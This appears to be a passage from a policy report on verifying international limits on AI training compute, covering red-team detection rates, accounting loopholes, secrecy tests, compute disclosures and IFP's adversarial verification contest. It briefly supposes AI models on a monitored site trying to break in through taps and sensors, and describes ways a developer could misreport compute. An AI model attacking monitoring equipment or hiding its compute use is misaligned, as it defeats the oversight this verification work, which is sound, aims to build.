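A red team's score means little without the number of attempts. If monitors catch all five violations in a test, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they catch 20 out of 20, the lower bound rises to 86%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, and trying the same trick 20 times amounts to one attempt. The organisers would therefore have to publish how the attacks differed, perhaps after fixing the weaknesses those attacks exposed.

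Misreporting is harder to score than hiding, because honest accountants can disagree about how much computing a model took. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes, and propose seven principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game, avoid penalising companies for responsible precautions, and work the same way across jurisdictions. For example, a developer might use an old model to write the training text for a new one. If the rule counts only the new model's training, the developer can move much of the computing into writing the text and truthfully report a small run. A government would need to settle such questions before the red team starts, or the two sides will argue afterwards about whether an attack was a violation.

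The government also has to publish detection and false-alarm rates measured at the same settings, since monitors who flag everything will catch every cheat. If inspectors have time to investigate only ten innocent jobs out of 10,000, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%, and published classifiers are probably far from achieving that.

Detecting a hidden run quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately. If monitors have a 10% chance each week of noticing a hidden run, they would catch a 13-week run 75% of the time but a four-week run only 34% of the time. A cheat with 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four weeks. A late alarm still has some value because other states can respond before the cheat uses the model, but by then somebody may have copied it to another site.

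### Secrets and the government's own chips

Officials could test whether monitoring exposes secrets by planting false ones. They might run an invented experiment on an unusual schedule, give the monitoring data to analysts playing the rival's intelligence service, and see whether they can reconstruct the experiment. The analysts should also have satellite pictures, job advertisements and anything else a real service could get. The American warhead trial of 1967 similarly counted the secrets it exposed.

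Existing disclosure laws are vague about the boundary between what developers must disclose and what they can keep secret. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that neither the law nor any official guidance explains how much detail would satisfy this requirement without revealing trade secrets.

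Monitoring equipment can also give an intruder new ways in. IFP warns of a trade-off between making a cluster fully verifiable and securing it against the most capable states, so it wants the government to build two separate facilities. It cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure facility. The secrecy test would have to include attempts by insiders and by the AI models running on the site to break in through the taps and sensors.

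The same California law exempts systems that developers build for national security and offer only to federal bodies, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A rival government will care how many chips these exemptions cover. If armed forces and intelligence agencies held 2% of five million chips, those 100,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The exempt stock would be twice as large as the 1% error in the civilian register, so improving the register further would do little to reassure anyone. A government unwilling to reveal where its military chips are could declare their total number, which a rival could compare with production minus civilian sales.

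### Foreign chips and powerful companies

American companies already use several kinds of chip, which makes a national trial somewhat more useful abroad. Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, by Bug's figures, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A measure that worked on all four would be easier to adapt than one built around a security feature that only Nvidia provides. But American companies designed all four, so Chinese officials would want the same results for Huawei's chips. They could get those results by running the published tests themselves.

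Much depends on where the monitoring takes place. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between hostile states, argues that the two sides don't need processors they both trust. If the monitoring devices sit outside the chip, engineers have less to redo for each new chip design.

The size of AI companies has made enforcement the hardest test to meet. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, or about $2 million an hour, so California's maximum fine of $1 million would equal half an hour of computing. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter ran at an annual pace of $46 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.4 billion, or four weeks of computing. A company might seriously weigh a fine of that size against the value of finishing a forbidden run.

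A government could order a leading developer, without warning, to stop a particular training run and have outsiders confirm when it stopped. This would show more than a schedule of fines. If the developer had agreed to the exercise, the result would not show whether the government could stop one that resisted. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not test the power to stop a training run, because it did not restrict training.

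### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published the design that comes closest to measuring what a treaty on AI research would limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland sees this as a first step towards "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

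Investors already get a rough breakdown of how Anthropic uses its computing power. The company's filing for its stock-market listing implies that serving customers took at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. These are shares of spending, partly estimated by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it decides the split. Auditors would have to divide the 66% into capability research, safety research and other internal work, on machines that may change tasks from hour to hour.

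Auditors would have to check that the computing they can see is split the way the company claims, and that the company has no computing they can't see. Lifland's central argument is that almost every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks. For example, suppose a rule makes companies wait three months before using a new model internally. To enforce it, an auditor must establish that none of the company's chips, declared or hidden, is running that model, and that the company isn't getting the same research done by a model it has officially released to customers. Even a rule that only demands safeguards requires checking for hidden chips, since a company could switch the safeguards off on them.

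Lifland also argues against limiting only large training runs. While companies waited for permission, their researchers would keep improving the software, and the unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities once officials approved a run. China might steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland therefore prefers a cap on the computing used for AI research, such as 10% of the total. Enforcing such a cap requires knowing how companies allocate their computing.

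*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for a stricter standard, tamper-proof evidence of each individual job, because totals such as the fraction of computing spent on training reveal little about compliance and will not stop covert development. Even if a company with 500,000 chips makes a disclosure that is accurate to within one percentage point, 5,000 chips could be doing something else, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Lifland's auditors might see individual jobs even if the public sees only percentages, but the quality of the system would then depend on records that foreigners never receive.

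The disclosures could provide good evidence on false alarms and commercial secrecy, because auditors would work with real companies every day and learn how often an honest report looks wrong. Auditors could also compile a good inventory of company chips from purchase records and site visits. If the law required the reports, they would also test enforcement. However, the proposal covers only companies, so it leaves out a ministry with its own data centre. Auditors would also not know how well the system works against a state until someone with a state's resources attacked it.

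### A consortium, a contest and a data centre

IFP's August 2026 programme would supply those attackers. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set targets, pay engineers, and give them hardware to experiment on and break. Few people have built anything so far because the hardware is so expensive. A single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions.

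For narrow problems, the consortium would offer prizes. IFP cites as a precedent ZPrize, a set of contests that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, and one category improved 150-fold. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original work, a 150-fold gain still leaves it needing almost 7,000 times as much, so prizes alone may not make such proofs practical for every job.

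The more ambitious part is an adversarial contest, which Lucid Computing and others are also developing. Each team, perhaps a national AI institute or a company, would receive a small cluster and run real AI work on it. The teams would then make mock agreements, for example not to train a new model or run a particular set of weights. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that some mock rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows further training only if its purpose is to make a model safer.

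IFP suggests that the contest use clusters below one megawatt, enough for at most about 1,400 H100s. In 90 days these could perform 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a team could actually carry out a run that the MIRI draft would ban. The organisers could then measure how long the other teams took to notice and count false accusations. Judges would also examine the designs on paper, because a contest is unlikely to expose a weakness that depends on blackmailing an employee or tampering with chips at the factory.

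The consortium would later combine the components in a fully verifiable data centre, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat its verification. This would be the best national test yet proposed for detecting hidden and misreported use. IFP leaves undeclared sites to intelligence agencies, whose results a government could hardly publish.

| Test | Verified compute disclosures | IFP's programme |
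|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Company chips only | Registry of American chip sales; intelligence for the rest |
| Hidden or misreported use | Untested until a red team attacks it | Contest and data centre could measure it at declared sites |
| False alarms | Could measure in daily use | Could measure in the contest |
| Time to detection | Depends on how often auditors look | Could measure on small clusters |
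| Protection of secrets | Commercial secrets | Could measure, if organisers plant secrets |
| Military and intelligence projects | Open | Open |
| Another country's chips | Open | Possible if foreign teams bring their own |
| Enforcement | Only if the reports become law | Open |
| Results that foreigners can check | Published percentages | Contest results, if foreign teams take part |

Carrying out both proposals would cover more than either alone, because the contest could supply the auditors with red teams and tested devices. Neither proposal includes a count of the government's own chips, and adding one would require a political decision.

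### National, observed and joint trials

A government can run these tests alone, invite foreigners to watch, or share control with them.

| Trial | What the rival could learn | What it would still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| National | Cost, staffing, effect on ordinary work, and any failures the host admits | The data, the red team's effort and everything the host left out |
| Observed | How the procedures work, and where the host restricts access | The choice of site and attacks, and the host's equipment |
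| Joint, on both territories | How the system performs against the rival's own attackers, and on its own chips | Whether either state has undeclared sites |

A national trial is the quickest option, and IFP deliberately accepts its main weakness, limited foreign support, because the technology is urgent. Ideally, IFP would like other governments to take part in the research or at least see it. Putting speed first is sensible for building a device that works, but it is a poor way to persuade China, because in the earlier Bayesian example a rival's confidence rose only from 30% to 36% when it suspected the red team of holding back.

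Observers could reduce that suspicion if they received the raw measurements and could choose some of the attacks on the day. They would also learn how the host responds to inconvenient requests. Either country could go first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has four years' experience of regulating AI, and that future breakthroughs in AI safety may come from there. American officials who watched a Chinese filing from start to finish would learn how such an office works, but little about chips.

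Governments would learn the most from joint trials, as they did from the 1988 test-site experiment, because each side would bring its own instruments. Joint trials also risk exposing the most secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation between rivals carries risks that governments should weigh. The two sides could limit those risks by starting with a purpose-built cluster, public models and planted secrets. Such a trial would show whether taps and re-runs work, and engineers from both countries could take the equipment apart afterwards.

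Even a joint trial would be least useful for detecting hidden sites. The Americans could set up 320 chips in a warehouse and ask Chinese officials to find them, but a Chinese success might reveal an informer or a compromised network. Either government would therefore have good reason to fail such a test on purpose. To check the chip inventory, each side would learn more by exchanging production records and letting the other trace a random sample of chips.

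### The cost of waiting for proof

Some advocates of a slowdown think this testing would waste time that the world doesn't have. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could put inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, without needing tools that protect secrets and withstand a hostile government. The inspectors would question staff, visit data centres, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information. The inspectors would learn trade secrets, but the article considers that a modest loss because spies and departing employees already take so many. Better tools could follow during the slowdown.

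This is a serious alternative for declared sites. An experienced inspector with a company's work logs might well find a forbidden project sooner than someone monitoring its power use. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, which governments might accept if they were frightened enough of AI. But the proposal needs the inventory test as much as the technical schemes do. AI Frontiers relies mainly on chip companies' sales records to rule out hidden projects, and smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of chips that can no longer be traced through those records. Inspectors at private companies would also be unable to see work in a military laboratory.

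A better way to deal with delay is to require only the proof that each agreement needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that some agreements need no new hardware. Two governments can promise to warn each other of serious accidents without passing any of the nine tests. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP could work with an inventory error of about 6%, a thousand times the error that a ban at 10²⁴ would allow.

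A limit that high might not constrain developers for long. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, developers could achieve with 10²⁶ FLOP next year what takes 10²⁷ now. The parties could agree in advance to lower the limit as their inventories improve. For example, the limit would drop to 10²⁶ once each had shown the other an error below 0.6%. This would keep an agreement in force while the harder tests went on, and give both parties a reason to pass them.

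None of this would help if China objected to the bargain itself. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and wants to raise the ratio to well over a hundred, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. If both are right about China's position, a larger American lead would put more pressure on Beijing to negotiate, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to accept a deal that froze that lead, even with a perfect register.
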